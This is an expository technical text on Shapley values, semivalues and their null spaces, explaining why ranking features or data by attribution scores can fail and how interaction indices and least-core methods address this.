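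For an additive utility function U(S) = b + Σ xᵢ, the player in position k belongs to S_k and to every later coalition, so its weight counts n + 1 − k times:

AUC = nb + n·x(first) + (n − 1)·x(second) + … + 1·x(last).

By the rearrangement inequality, this sum is largest when the largest weights have the largest multipliers. We can see this by swapping the players in positions k and k + 1, which changes only the coalition S_k. Its utility changes by the difference between the two weights, so the swap raises the AUC if the later player has the larger weight. Every order that isn't sorted from largest to smallest weight contains such a pair, so only sorted orders maximise the AUC. The Shapley values of an additive function are its weights, so sorting by Shapley value maximises the AUC.

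For other utility functions, Li and colleagues show that sorting by a semivalue gives the best order for the additive approximation of U that has the smallest weighted sum of squared errors. How good that order is for U itself depends on what the approximation leaves out.

With two players, the Shapley values are enough to determine the best order. The two orders differ only in whether U({1}) or U({2}) comes first, and the Shapley values determine which is larger. Kwon and Zou's *WeightedSHAP* (2022) reports failures with two features, and more of them as the features become more correlated, but it uses a different measure, the error in recovering the model's full prediction.

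Ranking features by Shapley value can fail to give the best order even with only three features. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) considers three features worth 3, 2 and 1 alone, where features 1 and 2 overlap. If the overlap reduces their combined value by 1.5, the Shapley value subtracts half of that from each, and the scores are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Adding the features in order of score (1, 2, 3) gives an AUC of 3 + 3.5 + 4.5 = 11. The order 1, 3, 2 gives 3 + 4 + 4.5 = 11.5, because the overlap doesn't reduce the total until the last step.

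*FastSHAP* (2021) compares methods for estimating Shapley values on images by their inclusion AUC, because the true values take too much computation. But exact Shapley values do not always give the highest AUC, so a higher AUC does not prove that an estimate is more accurate.

### How the null space rewards an order

As players join in order, the basis function U_G from the previous section is 0 until the first member of the group G joins, 1 until the second joins, and 0 from then on. Its inclusion AUC is therefore the position of the second member minus the position of the first. Adding U_G to a utility function changes no score, but it raises each order's inclusion AUC by this difference.

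With three players there are only four groups, so we can list every reward. The last two columns give the AUC under the OR function, |S|/3 + ⅓U₁₂, and the AND function, |S|/3 − ⅓U₁₂. The term |S|/3 adds 2 to the AUC of every order, so the AUC differs between orders only through the reward for {1,2}.

| Orders | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} | AUC, OR | AUC, AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7/3 | 5/3 |
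| 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8/3 | 4/3 |
| 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7/3 | 5/3 |

The two best orders under OR are the two worst under AND, although both functions have the same scores. The best orders separate features 1 and 2 under OR, where they duplicate each other, and place them side by side under AND, where each is useful only with the other.

The two functions also differ in whether a single order can pass through a best subset of every size. Under OR, the order 1, 3, 2 does. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that if each best subset contains the best subset one size smaller, the order with the highest AUC finds them all. Additive functions satisfy this condition. Under AND, no order finds both the best single feature, 3, and the best pair, {1,2}. An order that did would have an AUC of 2, but the highest possible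 is 5/3.

### Making a chosen order the best

Li and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 extends this reversal to every utility function. It states that, for n ≥ 3, one can divide the orders into at least two classes so that, for any utility function and any class, adding a suitable function from the null space moves all the best orders into that class.

For each order π, the proof defines a reward vector r_π whose entries are the rewards r_π(G) for all groups G of two or more players. Every member of the null space is a weighted sum K = Σ a_G U_G (plus a constant, if U(∅) is free, which affects all orders equally). The inclusion AUC of K under π is Σ a_G r_π(G), the dot product of the coefficients with the reward vector.

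All reward vectors have the same length. Relabelling the players turns any order into any other and only rearranges the groups, so every reward vector contains the same numbers in different places. With four players, seven of the eleven groups have a reward of 1, three have a reward of 2 and one has a reward of 3. The squared length is therefore 7 × 1 + 3 × 4 + 1 × 9 = 28 for all 24 orders.

Now choose a target order σ and use its own rewards as the coefficients:

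K_σ = Σ r_σ(G) U_G.

The AUC of an order π under K_σ is the dot product of r_π and r_σ. For vectors of equal length, the dot product is largest when the two are identical. So the orders with the highest AUC under K_σ are σ and any others with the same reward vector.

The last step is to add a multiple cK_σ to the utility function U. The scores do not change, and the AUC of each order rises by c times its AUC under K_σ. Rewards are whole numbers, so every order outside the class of σ gains at least c less than σ does. If c is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest AUC under U, this difference is larger than any lead such an order had over σ, so all the best orders under U + cK_σ are in the class of σ.

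#### The size of the classes

The theorem proves only that grouping the orders by reward vector gives at least two classes. The rewards determine which orders belong to each class.

The reward for a pair of players is the distance between their positions. These distances determine the order up to reversal, because the two players at distance n − 1 are at the ends, and the distances from one end give everyone else's position. A class therefore contains at most an order and its reverse.

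With three players, each class contains an order and its reverse. The only group of more than two players is {1,2,3}, which earns 1 in every order, so reversal changes nothing and the six orders form the three classes in the table. With four or more players, the group of players in positions 1, 2 and n of σ earns 1 in σ. In the reverse order, those players are in positions n, n − 1 and 1, so the group earns n − 2, which is at least 2. The two reward vectors therefore differ, and each class contains a single order.

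For example, suppose that four features have the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the utility function is additive with U(∅) = 0, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 is best, with an AUC of 30, and the order 4, 3, 2, 1 is worst, with 20. If σ is this worst order, K_σ has an AUC of 28 for σ and at most 27 for every other order. Adding 11K_σ to the utility function raises the AUC of σ to 20 + 308 = 328, while no other order can exceed 30 + 297 = 327. The scores are unchanged, but the only best order is now the reverse of the ranking they give.

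With three players, the scores give a little more information about the best order. An order and its reverse receive the same rewards, so the difference between their AUCs depends only on the scores. It equals twice the first player's score minus twice the last player's. If all three scores differ, this rules out the three of the six orders that start with a lower-scoring player than they end with. The theorem shows that any of the remaining three can be best.

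### How far the result extends

Adding a large multiple of K_σ can push utilities far outside any realistic range and make utility fall when a player joins, but the failure can occur without either effect. As with single comparisons, a small change to a tied additive function is enough. If all players have the same positive weight, adding a small multiple of K_σ keeps the function monotone and, with four or more players, makes σ the only best order. This still works if the original weights differ very slightly, and the scores then favour one order while another is best. When the utilities must also stay monotone, very unequal scores leave less room to change the best order.

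Part of the proof also works for the Banzhaf value. If G is a pair, each member adds 1 when the other is absent and −1 when the other is present. The Banzhaf value gives the two cases equal weight, so U_G has Banzhaf scores of zero as well. The rewards for pairs distinguish an order from all others except its reverse. So for any Banzhaf scores and any chosen order, some utility function with those scores has no best order other than the chosen one or its reverse.

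The deletion metric, also from *RISE*, removes players from most to least important, and a lower area is better. Removing players in one order passes through the same coalitions as adding them in the reverse order, apart from the full and empty coalitions. Subtracting a large multiple of K_σ makes σ the unique worst order for inclusion, so its reverse is the unique best order for deletion.

Some methods try to do well on both metrics at once. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, relate this aim to finding a subset with high utility whose complement has low utility, which means maximising ½[U(S) − U(N without S)]. Their Proposition 1 shows that, for every linear attribution value with more than three features, there is some pair of subsets for which no test based on the scores can tell which does better on this objective more reliably than a random guess, in the same worst-case sense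 as Wang and colleagues' theorem. This is weaker than Theorem 4.1 in one respect, since it establishes only that such a pair exists. They also observed the link between the objective and the two metrics in experiments but did not prove it.

### Adding scores across utility functions

Linearity allows people to score each part of a problem separately and add the results. Li and colleagues give a four-player example in which this goes as badly as possible. Random search found it instantly, which suggests that such cases are not rare among arbitrary functions. The utilities are:

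| Coalition | U | U′ | U + U′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 4 | −5 | −1 |
| {1} | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| {2} | −4 | −7 | −11 |
| {3} | 2 | −10 | −8 |
| {4} | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| {1,2} | −8 | 7 | −1 |
| {1,3} | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| {1,4} | −10 | −6 | −16 |
| {2,3} | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| {2,4} | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| {3,4} | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| {1,2,3} | −8 | 9 | 1 |
| {1,2,4} | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| {1,3,4} | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| {2,3,4} | 4 | −10 | −6 |
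| {1,2,3,4} | −3 | −5 | −8 |

Computing the Shapley values and the AUC of all 24 orders gives:

| | U | U′ | U + U′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of players 1 to 4 | −5, −11/3, −1/3, 2 | 21/4, 5/12, −29/12, −13/4 | 1/4, −13/4, −11/4, −5/4 |
| Order by score | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 3, 2 |
| AUC of that order | 10 | 9 | −30 |
| Highest AUC | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Lowest AUC | −23 | −29 | −30 |

Sorting by score gives the best order for U and for U′, but the worst of all 24 orders for U + U′, whose best order is 4, 2, 1, 3. Computing the Shapley values of U + U′ from scratch gives the same scores, so the failure is not an arithmetic error. It happens because the two score vectors largely cancel when added, while the null-space parts do not. In the sum, the scores put 1, 4, 3, 2 ahead of 4, 2, 1, 3 by only 5.5, and the null-space part puts 4, 2, 1, 3 ahead by 35.5.

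The result does not depend on the negative utilities. Adding 14 times the coalition size to each function makes both monotone. This raises each function's scores by 14 and its AUCs by 140, so ordering the features by score is still best for each function and worst for the sum.

Li and colleagues take the example as a warning about the common practice of summing score vectors. How much this warning applies depends on the functions behind the scores. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) sum a training example's scores over all training steps and validation examples. The fastest version of their method approximates the effect of each step by an additive function of the training examples in the batch. A sum of additive functions is additive, so sorting by the summed scores is correct for the approximate utility. On GPT-2, an early language model, the approximation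 was generally within 10% of the true change in loss at a step. Their more accurate version loses this guarantee of correct sorting because it includes interactions between pairs of training examples.

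## What all semivalues together reveal, and what interaction scores add

Since semivalues differ in their null spaces, someone who doubts one score vector could compute several and combine them. With three players, this settles every comparison because enough semivalues determine the whole utility function. With four or more players, some differences between utility functions do not change any semivalue, and Fried describes these differences exactly in terms of dividends.

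### Dividends

The dividend of a group T is the part of its utility that none of its smaller subsets accounts for. We keep U(∅) = 0, so a single player's dividend is its utility alone, d₁ = U({1}). A pair's dividend is what remains after subtracting those of its members, d₁₂ = U({1,2}) − U({1}) − U({2}). In general,

d_T = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) U(R),

where the sum runs over all subsets R of T. Adding the dividends of all subsets of S gives back U(S), so the 2^n − 1 dividends contain the same information as the utilities.

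| Group | Dividend, OR | Dividend, AND |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 2/3 | 0 |
| {2} | 2/3 | 0 |
| {3} | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| {1,2} | −2/3 | 2/3 |
| All others | 0 | 0 |

In the OR function, features 1 and 2 are each worth 2/3 alone, and the pair's negative dividend removes the double counting when both are present. In the AND function, they are worth nothing alone, and all their value comes from the pair's dividend.

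The dividend d_T of a group T is added to the utility when the group's last member joins. Under the Shapley value, every member of T is equally likely to be last, so each gets d_T/|T|. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* gives the same equal split. Under the Banzhaf value each member gets d_T/2^(|T|−1), and under leave-one-out each gets the full d_T. Feature 1's Shapley score is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 in the OR function and 0 + 1/3 = 1/3 in the AND function. Its leave-one-out score is 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 in OR and 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 in AND.

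### One total per player and size

The weights of a semivalue depend only on coalition size, so each member's share of d_T depends only on the size of T. Let Lᵢ(t) be the total dividend of all groups of size t that contain player i. Every semivalue then has the form

φᵢ = g₁Lᵢ(1) + g₂Lᵢ(2) + … + gₙLᵢ(n),

and semivalues differ only in the shares g₁ to gₙ.

A family of semivalues that Giménez, in *Ability to Separate Situations with a Priori Coalition Structures*, calls binomial makes it easy to see how much one can recover. When player i joins, each other player is already present with probability α, independently of the rest. The other t − 1 members of a group are then all present with probability α^(t−1), so player i's score is

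Lᵢ(1) + αLᵢ(2) + α²Lᵢ(3) + … + α^(n−1)Lᵢ(n).

Setting α = ½ gives the Banzhaf value, setting α = 1 gives leave-one-out, and averaging over all α from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. The score is a polynomial in α with n coefficients, so its values at n different α determine every Lᵢ(t). Other semivalues add no information because they are weighted sums of the same totals. This is Fried's Theorem 3.1, which states that all semivalues together determine each player's total dividend at each group size and nothing else.

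With n players and n sizes, there are n² totals. Only one group has size n, so all players have the same total at that size. That leaves n² − n + 1 independent numbers.

| Players | Free utilities | Numbers all semivalues determine | Left undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 91 | 932 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 381 | 1,048,194 |

For ten players, the Shapley value alone leaves 1,013 dimensions open, and adding every other semivalue only reduces this to 932.

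The count is older than Fried's paper. Kleinberg and Weiss, in *Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value*, used the symmetries of relabelling the players to split up the functions with zero Shapley scores. Amer and colleagues then worked out which functions have zero scores under every semivalue, a space they call the shared kernel. Crisman and Orrison (2015), in *Representation Theory of the Symmetric Group in Voting Theory and Game Theory*, surveyed this work and asked whether the kernel has useful structure, which Fried set out to answer. Crisman and Orrison's account of the argument relies only on linearity and symmetry, as does Kiang's (2026) restatement in *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players*. The limit of n² − n + 1 therefore applies to every linear and symmetric attribution value, including those that are not semivalues.

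#### Which comparisons the totals settle

Giménez also gives the condition in terms of utilities. A function has zero scores under every semivalue exactly when, for each player i and each size s, the utilities of the size-s coalitions containing i add up to zero. So the semivalues together determine the average utility of the size-s coalitions that contain i, for every i and s.

At size 1, the average over coalitions containing i is U({i}). At size n − 1, the averages also determine each coalition's utility, because subtracting the total over coalitions containing i from the total over all coalitions of that size gives U(N without i). The semivalues therefore determine how any two coalitions compare if each has at most one member or lacks at most one.

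With five or more players, they settle no other comparisons. Take a coalition S with between 2 and n − 2 members, players i and j inside it, and players k and l outside. Consider the function that is 1 on S and on the coalition in which k and l replace i and j, −1 on the two coalitions in which only k replaces i or only l replaces j, and 0 everywhere else. Amer and colleagues showed that functions of this kind generate the whole shared kernel. For any other coalition T, we can choose the four players so that T is not the coalition with both replacements. The function then has different values on S and T, so adding a suitable multiple of it changes their order without changing any semivalue. With four players, the only other comparisons the averages settle are those between complementary pairs, such as {1,2} and {3,4}.

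For ten players, 231 of the 523,776 comparisons are recoverable. Anyone could make these directly by computing only 21 utilities besides U(∅), whereas the exact Shapley value generally requires all 1,024.

### A four-player function with no scores

The smallest examples have four players. Let H be 1 on {1,2} and {3,4}, −1 on {1,3} and {2,4}, and 0 on every other coalition. Its only non-zero dividends are

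d₁₂ = d₃₄ = 1 and d₁₃ = d₂₄ = −1.

Each player belongs to one pair with a dividend of 1 and one with a dividend of −1, so all its totals are zero and every semivalue gives it a score of zero. The four pairs form a closed loop, 1–2–4–3–1, along which the signs alternate.

Three players are too few because a loop of three pairs cannot alternate. If all three players have a total of zero at size 2, then

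d₁₂ + d₁₃ = 0, d₁₂ + d₂₃ = 0 and d₁₃ + d₂₃ = 0.

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives 2d₁₂ = 0, and the other two dividends are zero by the same argument. More generally, d₁₂ is half of L₁(2) + L₂(2) − L₃(2), so the totals determine it. For the OR function, these totals are −2/3, −2/3 and 0, so d₁₂ = −2/3, as in the table above. Four players have six pairs but only four totals at size 2, which leaves two dimensions free. Fried proves that loops like the one in H, with the same extra players added to all four groups, generate every function in the shared kernel for any number of players.

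H could not be a realistic utility function by itself. Under any function in the shared kernel, the utilities of each coalition size add up to zero, so unless the function is zero everywhere, some of them are negative. Such a function is never monotone. But it can be one part of a utility function that behaves well. Fried adds it to |S|², and subtracting it instead gives a second function with the same scores:

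| Coalition | \|S\|² + εH | \|S\|² − εH |
|---|---|---|
| One player | 1 | 1 |
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 4 + ε | 4 − ε |
| {1,3}, {2,4} | 4 − ε | 4 + ε |
| {1,4}, {2,3} | 4 | 4 |
| Three players | 9 | 9 |
| All four | 16 | 16 |

For any positive ε, {1,2} is better than {1,3} under one function and worse under the other, although the two functions have the same scores under every semivalue. Both functions are convex for ε below 2, which means a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition grows. Under |S|², a player adds 2k + 1 to a coalition of size k, so its contribution rises by 2 with each extra member, and εH changes that rise by at most ε. Both functions are monotone for ε below 3.

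All four players have equal scores here, but the reversal can also occur when scores differ. If we start from |S|² − H and add 1 to the utility of every coalition that contains player 2, every semivalue gives player 2 exactly 1 more than player 3. Yet {1,2} has utility 4 − 1 + 1 = 4, while {1,3} has utility 4 + 1 = 5.

It also does not depend on increasing returns, which are unusual for training data. Suppose that a model's accuracy with 1, 2, 3 and 4 datasets is 0.4375, 0.75, 0.9375 and 1, whichever datasets they are. Adding or subtracting H/16 changes the accuracy of four of the pairs to 0.8125 or 0.6875. The function is still monotone with diminishing returns, and no semivalue shows which pairs give the higher accuracy.

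Such coincidences are common among voting rules. Fried enumerated all 7,579 monotone rules for five players in which U is 0 or 1, the empty coalition loses and the full coalition wins. A third of them (2,524) share all their semivalue scores with at least one other rule. In a weighted rule, each player has a number of votes and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. Of the 7,579 rules, 3,285 are weighted, and none of these shares all its scores with another rule. Fried conjectures, but has not proved, that the same holds for weighted rules with any number of players.

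When players can take part to different degrees, three players are enough. *What Multichoice Values Cannot See* (Fried, 2026) considers players with three or more levels, such as a feature that can be off, weakened or on. Number the levels 0, 1 and 2, and let a function be 1 when players 1, 2 and 3 are at levels (0,1,2), (1,2,0) or (2,0,1), −1 when they are at (0,2,1), (2,1,0) or (1,0,2), and 0 otherwise. Under a linear and symmetric attribution value, a player's score can depend on its own level and on how many others are at each level, but not on which others. Swapping the other two players' levels flips the function's sign, so the contributions always cancel.

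### Groups that rearrange their joint effects

If a market pays data sellers according to a semivalue, a group of sellers can change how their data work together without changing what anyone inside or outside the group earns, whichever semivalue the market uses. Suppose sellers 1 to 4 alter their datasets so that the utility changes by a multiple of H, where H now depends only on which of these four are present. Sellers 1 and 2 then complement each other more, and sellers 1 and 3 less. A buyer with money for only two of the four datasets may now want a different pair, but can't tell this from the payments.

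According to Fried's Theorem 8.2, a group of c players can rearrange its internal dividends in 2^c − c² + c − 2 independent ways without affecting any semivalue. This number is 0 for three players, 2 for four, 10 for five and 32 for six. If the utility function is strictly convex, it can remain convex after a small enough rearrangement. Requiring joint effects to be economically plausible therefore does not protect the market.

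Knowing in advance which players belong together helps only partly. Giménez studies semivalues modified to use known blocks of players, where every block other than the player's own joins as a whole. With five or more players, these modified values detect many functions that ordinary semivalues miss, but they still give H zero scores. Player 1's marginal contribution under H is 1 when player 2 is present without player 3, −1 when player 3 is present without player 2, and 0 otherwise. The modified values make players 2 and 3 equally likely to be present, even if only one of them is in player 1's block, so the positive and negative contributions cancel.

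Interchangeable players reduce the number of free utilities much more. Kiang's example is the UN Security Council, with five permanent and ten elected members. If members of the same type are interchangeable, only 65 of the 32,767 utilities are free. Kiang's formulas imply that linear and symmetric values determine 29 of these 65 dimensions.

### How much of a function the semivalues capture

The dimension counts don't distinguish between utility functions. To measure particular ones, Fried splits each into two orthogonal parts, one that the semivalues determine and one in the shared kernel. The function's "visibility" is the determined part's share of the sum of squared utilities. A visibility of 1 means the part in the shared kernel is zero.

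The measurements use ten players and all 1,024 coalitions. Fried averaged over 100 instances for each family with random parameters and over 200 fully random functions. The last column repeats the calculation with squared dividends instead of squared utilities.

| Utility function | What U(S) measures | Visibility, by utilities | Visibility, by dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | \|S\|² | 1.000 | 1.000 |
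| Airport | Cost of the runway that the most demanding member needs | 0.996 | 0.919 |
| Spanning tree | Cost of connecting the members to a source | 0.995 | 0.777 |
| Bankruptcy | What the estate leaves after paying all non-members | 0.982 | 0.536 |
| Glove market | Pairs that the members' left and right gloves make | 0.946 | 0.974 |
| Weighted majority | 1 if the members have enough votes, otherwise 0 | 0.904 | 0.639 |
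| Unanimity | 1 if four particular players are all present, otherwise 0 | 0.591 | 0.048 |
| Random | An independent random number for each coalition | 0.089 | 0.640 |

Most of the classical examples score between 0.90 and 1.00. The random functions score 0.089, which is the ratio of dimensions, 91/1,023. Fried suggests that the Shapley value earned its reputation on problems whose utilities consist mostly of totals, and that applications such as data markets and feature attribution are less favourable. The table can't confirm that these applications are less favourable, because it contains no machine-learning model. Fried also describes the families as stylised representatives and says the table illustrates the theory but does not establish a historical claim.

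The results depend heavily on the metric. When measured by dividends, random functions rise to 0.640, above bankruptcy and level with weighted majority, while unanimity falls to 0.048. The unanimity function has only one non-zero dividend among the 210 groups of four, and the semivalues determine only ten of those 210 dimensions, so its share is 10/210, or 0.048. Fried therefore compares the classical examples with the random baseline only by utilities.

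High visibility also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. The four-player function |S|² + H has a visibility of 680/684, or 0.994, but the order of its pairs depends entirely on the remaining 0.006. Much of the sum of squares comes from larger coalitions having higher utility, which doesn't help in choosing among coalitions of the same size. The measure also pools all semivalues, while a user with only the Shapley scores has ten numbers instead of 91.

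### Scores for pairs and larger groups

Semivalues lose the information about which players produce a joint effect together. An interaction index restores some of it by scoring groups as well as single players. For a pair i and j, the basic quantity is the amount by which j's presence changes i's marginal contribution:

Δᵢⱼ(S) = U(S ∪ {i,j}) − U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S ∪ {j}) + U(S).

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the formula for the Shapley interaction index, which averages Δᵢⱼ(S) over the coalitions S without i and j, with the same total weight for each size of S. A positive score means the two players complement each other, and a negative one means they are redundant. For features 1 and 2, the score is −2/3 in the OR function and 2/3 in the AND function. In H, it is 1 for the pairs {1,2} and {3,4} and −1 for {1,3} and {2,4}, a difference that no semivalue shows.

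If no group of more than two players has a dividend, pair scores repair the usual ranking rule completely. In that case Iᵢⱼ, the interaction score of i and j, equals the pair's dividend, and the Shapley value gives half of it to each member. Summing the Shapley scores of a coalition therefore credits it with half of Iᵢⱼ whenever it contains only one of the two players. Subtracting these halves gives the exact utility:

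U(S) = Σ φᵢ − ½ Σ Iᵢⱼ,

where the first sum runs over the members of S and the second over the pairs with exactly one member in S. For {1,3}, this gives 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 in the OR function and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 in the AND function, both correct. For ten features it requires 55 numbers, ten for the single features and 45 for the pairs.

#### What each order recovers

When larger groups have dividends too, pair scores are no longer enough. The order of an interaction score is the number of players in the group it describes, and for a group of three or more the basic quantity is a similar alternating sum. As Gevaert and Saeys set out, that sum for a group T, starting from a coalition S, equals the total dividend of all groups made up of T and any members of S. Fried used this to work out what one learns from all interaction scores up to order d, under every possible weighting of coalition sizes.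 The number of dimensions is

Σ C(n, min(d, s, n − s)),

where s runs from 1 to n and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k players from n. For ten players this gives:

| Highest order | Dimensions recovered with every weighting | Gain from this order | Scores from one index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 91 | 10 |
| 2 | 336 | 245 | 55 |
| 3 | 711 | 375 | 175 |
| 4 | 981 | 270 | 385 |
| 5 | 1,023 | 42 | 637 |

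At order 5, half the number of players, the scores determine the whole utility function. In general this happens at n/2, rounded down.

The last column shows that a single interaction index determines less than the second column might suggest. The Shapley interaction index, for example, gives one number per group, so it can determine at most as many dimensions as there are groups. Orders 1 and 2 of a single index thus leave at least 968 of the 1,023 dimensions undetermined. Recovering 336 dimensions requires separating the scores by coalition size, which gives nine numbers for each pair instead of one.

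The scores up to order d, taken under every weighting, determine the utility of each coalition that contains at most d features or all but at most d of the features. For twenty features, the scores up to order 2 are enough to identify the best pair. But these scores recover only 3,271 of 1,048,575 dimensions, and the missing ones all concern coalitions of 3 to 17 features, the sizes involved in most selection problems.

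The same pattern limits interaction scores as a defence against manipulation. Let xᵢ be 1 if player i is present and 0 otherwise. H is then the product (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃). Multiplying it by a third difference, x₅ − x₆, gives a six-player function whose pair scores are all zero. The groups {1,2,5} and {1,2,6}, for example, have dividends of 1 and −1, which cancel in the score of {1,2}. Making the scores of each further order zero takes one more difference, and so two more players. Fried proves that scores up to order d detect any internal rearrangement by a group of up to 2d + 1 players, but that groups of 2d + 2 or more can rearrange undetected. Pair scores therefore protect against groups of up to five players, and scores for triples against groups of up to seven.

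#### Computing interaction scores for models

Computing the scores exactly requires the utilities of all 2^n coalitions of n features. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) computes the Faithful Shapley Interaction index, whose scores aim to reproduce the utilities as closely as possible when added up, for twenty features, or about a million coalitions. The paper reports speed-ups of up to 280 times and a memory reduction of 290 times over earlier methods. At this scale the scores may help people understand a model, but they are not needed for ranking, because anyone who has all the utilities can compare the coalitions directly.

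For larger problems, researchers fit a simpler model to a sample of coalitions and compute the interactions from it. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) use an ensemble of decision trees, from which they can compute interaction scores exactly in polynomial time. They then estimate the interactions in the trees' remaining error and add them as a correction. On 54 tabular, image, text and graph datasets, their method had lower error than earlier ones with both small and large samples. Without the correction, it works for more than 1,000 features.

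The correction becomes unreliable at higher orders. With n features and Shapley interactions up to order k ≥ 2, the bound on the correction's variance grows in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of sampled coalitions. With 100 features, moving from pairs to triples multiplies the bound by 100. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the sample is much larger than n^(k−1).

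Language models often have hundreds of input words, so even listing all the interactions is impractical. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the few large ones with a sparse Fourier transform. This method writes the utility function as a sum of simple patterns and assumes that most have a weight near zero. With 100 features and interactions up to order 5, it takes about 20,000 runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by about a factor of ten. It reports that large interactions usually come with large interactions among their subsets, a structure that decision trees learn easily. It also reports that about 200 Fourier terms were enough to describe the model's behaviour on an input.

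None of this contradicts Fried's counts, which allow any utility function. The sampling methods succeed when the function has few important interactions. H alone would not fit the pattern that Butler and colleagues rely on, because it has pair effects but no single-player effects.

Butler and colleagues also tested selection directly by searching for the features whose removal would change a language model's output most. With an additive approximation, one removes the features with the largest coefficients. Their approximation includes interactions, so they had to find the best set with an integer program, which optimises over yes-or-no choices. Because the approximation had few terms, the search took little time compared with running the language model. The features it found changed the output over 20% more than those the additive methods selected.

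## Whether a nonlinear attribution value avoids the problem

Another remedy keeps one score per feature instead of adding interaction scores, but drops linearity, the axiom that creates the null space. Li and colleagues developed several such methods, the best of which ranked features better than semivalues did on most of their datasets. But all the methods they tested still give the OR and AND functions the same scores.

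### The case against linearity

If an attribution value is nonlinear, two utility functions may still have the same scores, but adding their difference to a third function can change that function's scores. The null-space proofs therefore do not apply to nonlinear values. Li and colleagues blame linearity for the unreliable orders in their Theorem 4.1.

Others had already questioned whether attribution needs the additivity axiom. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that the sum of two games has no especially clear meaning, and cite a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient". Ghorbani and Zou had argued that values for single test points should add up to the value for the whole test set. Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You’ll Love the Core*,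 reply that one can define the utility as accuracy on the whole test set from the start, so that no separate values need to be added.

Kumar and colleagues also give an example in which the Shapley value is uninformative. Suppose a model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent with mean zero. If any feature is missing, the expected output is zero, so only the full coalition has non-zero utility. Every feature then gets an equal share of the prediction, even if one has a much larger value than the rest. Symmetry alone forces these scores to be equal, whether or not the method is linear, because the features are interchangeable in this utility function. Yan and Procaccia accept that their own nonlinear method shares this limitation, which they attribute to how the game is set up.

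Dropping linearity also requires another axiom to replace it. Kumar and colleagues describe a rule that gives zero to features that never matter and splits the total equally among the rest. It satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, but in a linear model it gives every relevant feature the same score, whatever its coefficient. Li and colleagues exclude such rules with a consistency axiom. It requires that if a new player adds the same amount c to every coalition, the new player's score is c and the other players' scores do not change.

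### The egalitarian least core

Yan and Procaccia's method comes from a different idea of fairness. They treat the scores as payments and ask that every coalition receive at least its utility, so that no group would do better by leaving. This is often impossible, so the least core makes the largest shortfall e as small as possible. With U(∅) = 0, the problem is:

minimise e, subject to Σ xᵢ = U(N) over all players, and Σ xᵢ + e ≥ U(S) over the members of every coalition S.

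Many score vectors can achieve the same smallest e. The egalitarian least core is the one with the smallest sum of squares. Li and colleagues prove that it satisfies consistency, symmetry and efficiency, and that adding a constant to U does not change it. It also satisfies a monotonicity axiom, which says that a player's score cannot be negative if the player never lowers the utility, or positive if the player never raises it.

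Their proof that the egalitarian least core is nonlinear uses two players with U({1}) = −1, U({2}) = −2 and U({1,2}) = 0. The scores (0, 0) give every coalition at least its utility, so they are the egalitarian least core. The Shapley scores are (½, −½). With two players, the Shapley value always ranks the single players correctly, whereas the egalitarian least core ties them here. The tie depends on including the empty and full coalitions in the constraints. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) leaves them out, which allows e to be negative and makes the least-core scores (½, −½) as well.

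The least core has a clear advantage when a feature helps most coalitions but harms an important one. Nagarajan and colleagues call a feature, or group of features, a contextual distractor if adding it to all the others lowers the utility by at least some amount γ. The least core requires the others' scores to sum to at least their own utility minus e. Since the total of all scores is fixed, the distractor's score is at most e − γ. A semivalue can give the distractor a positive score because it averages over all contexts.

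Kera and colleagues illustrate this with four useful features and two distractors. The useful features add 6, 8, 12 and 14, and each distractor adds 5. A subset with all four useful features and no distractor also gets a bonus of 60.

| Feature | Shapley | One least-core solution | Egalitarian least core | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, adds 6 | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Useful, adds 8 | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
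| Useful, adds 12 | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful, adds 14 | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Distractor 1 | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Distractor 2 | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |

The second column shows the scores a standard solver returned, which are quite different for the two identical distractors. The egalitarian least core gives the distractors equal scores, but it also gives the four useful features equal scores, although they add different amounts. The nucleolus, which minimises the largest shortfall, then the second largest, and so on, ranks the useful features in order of how much they add.

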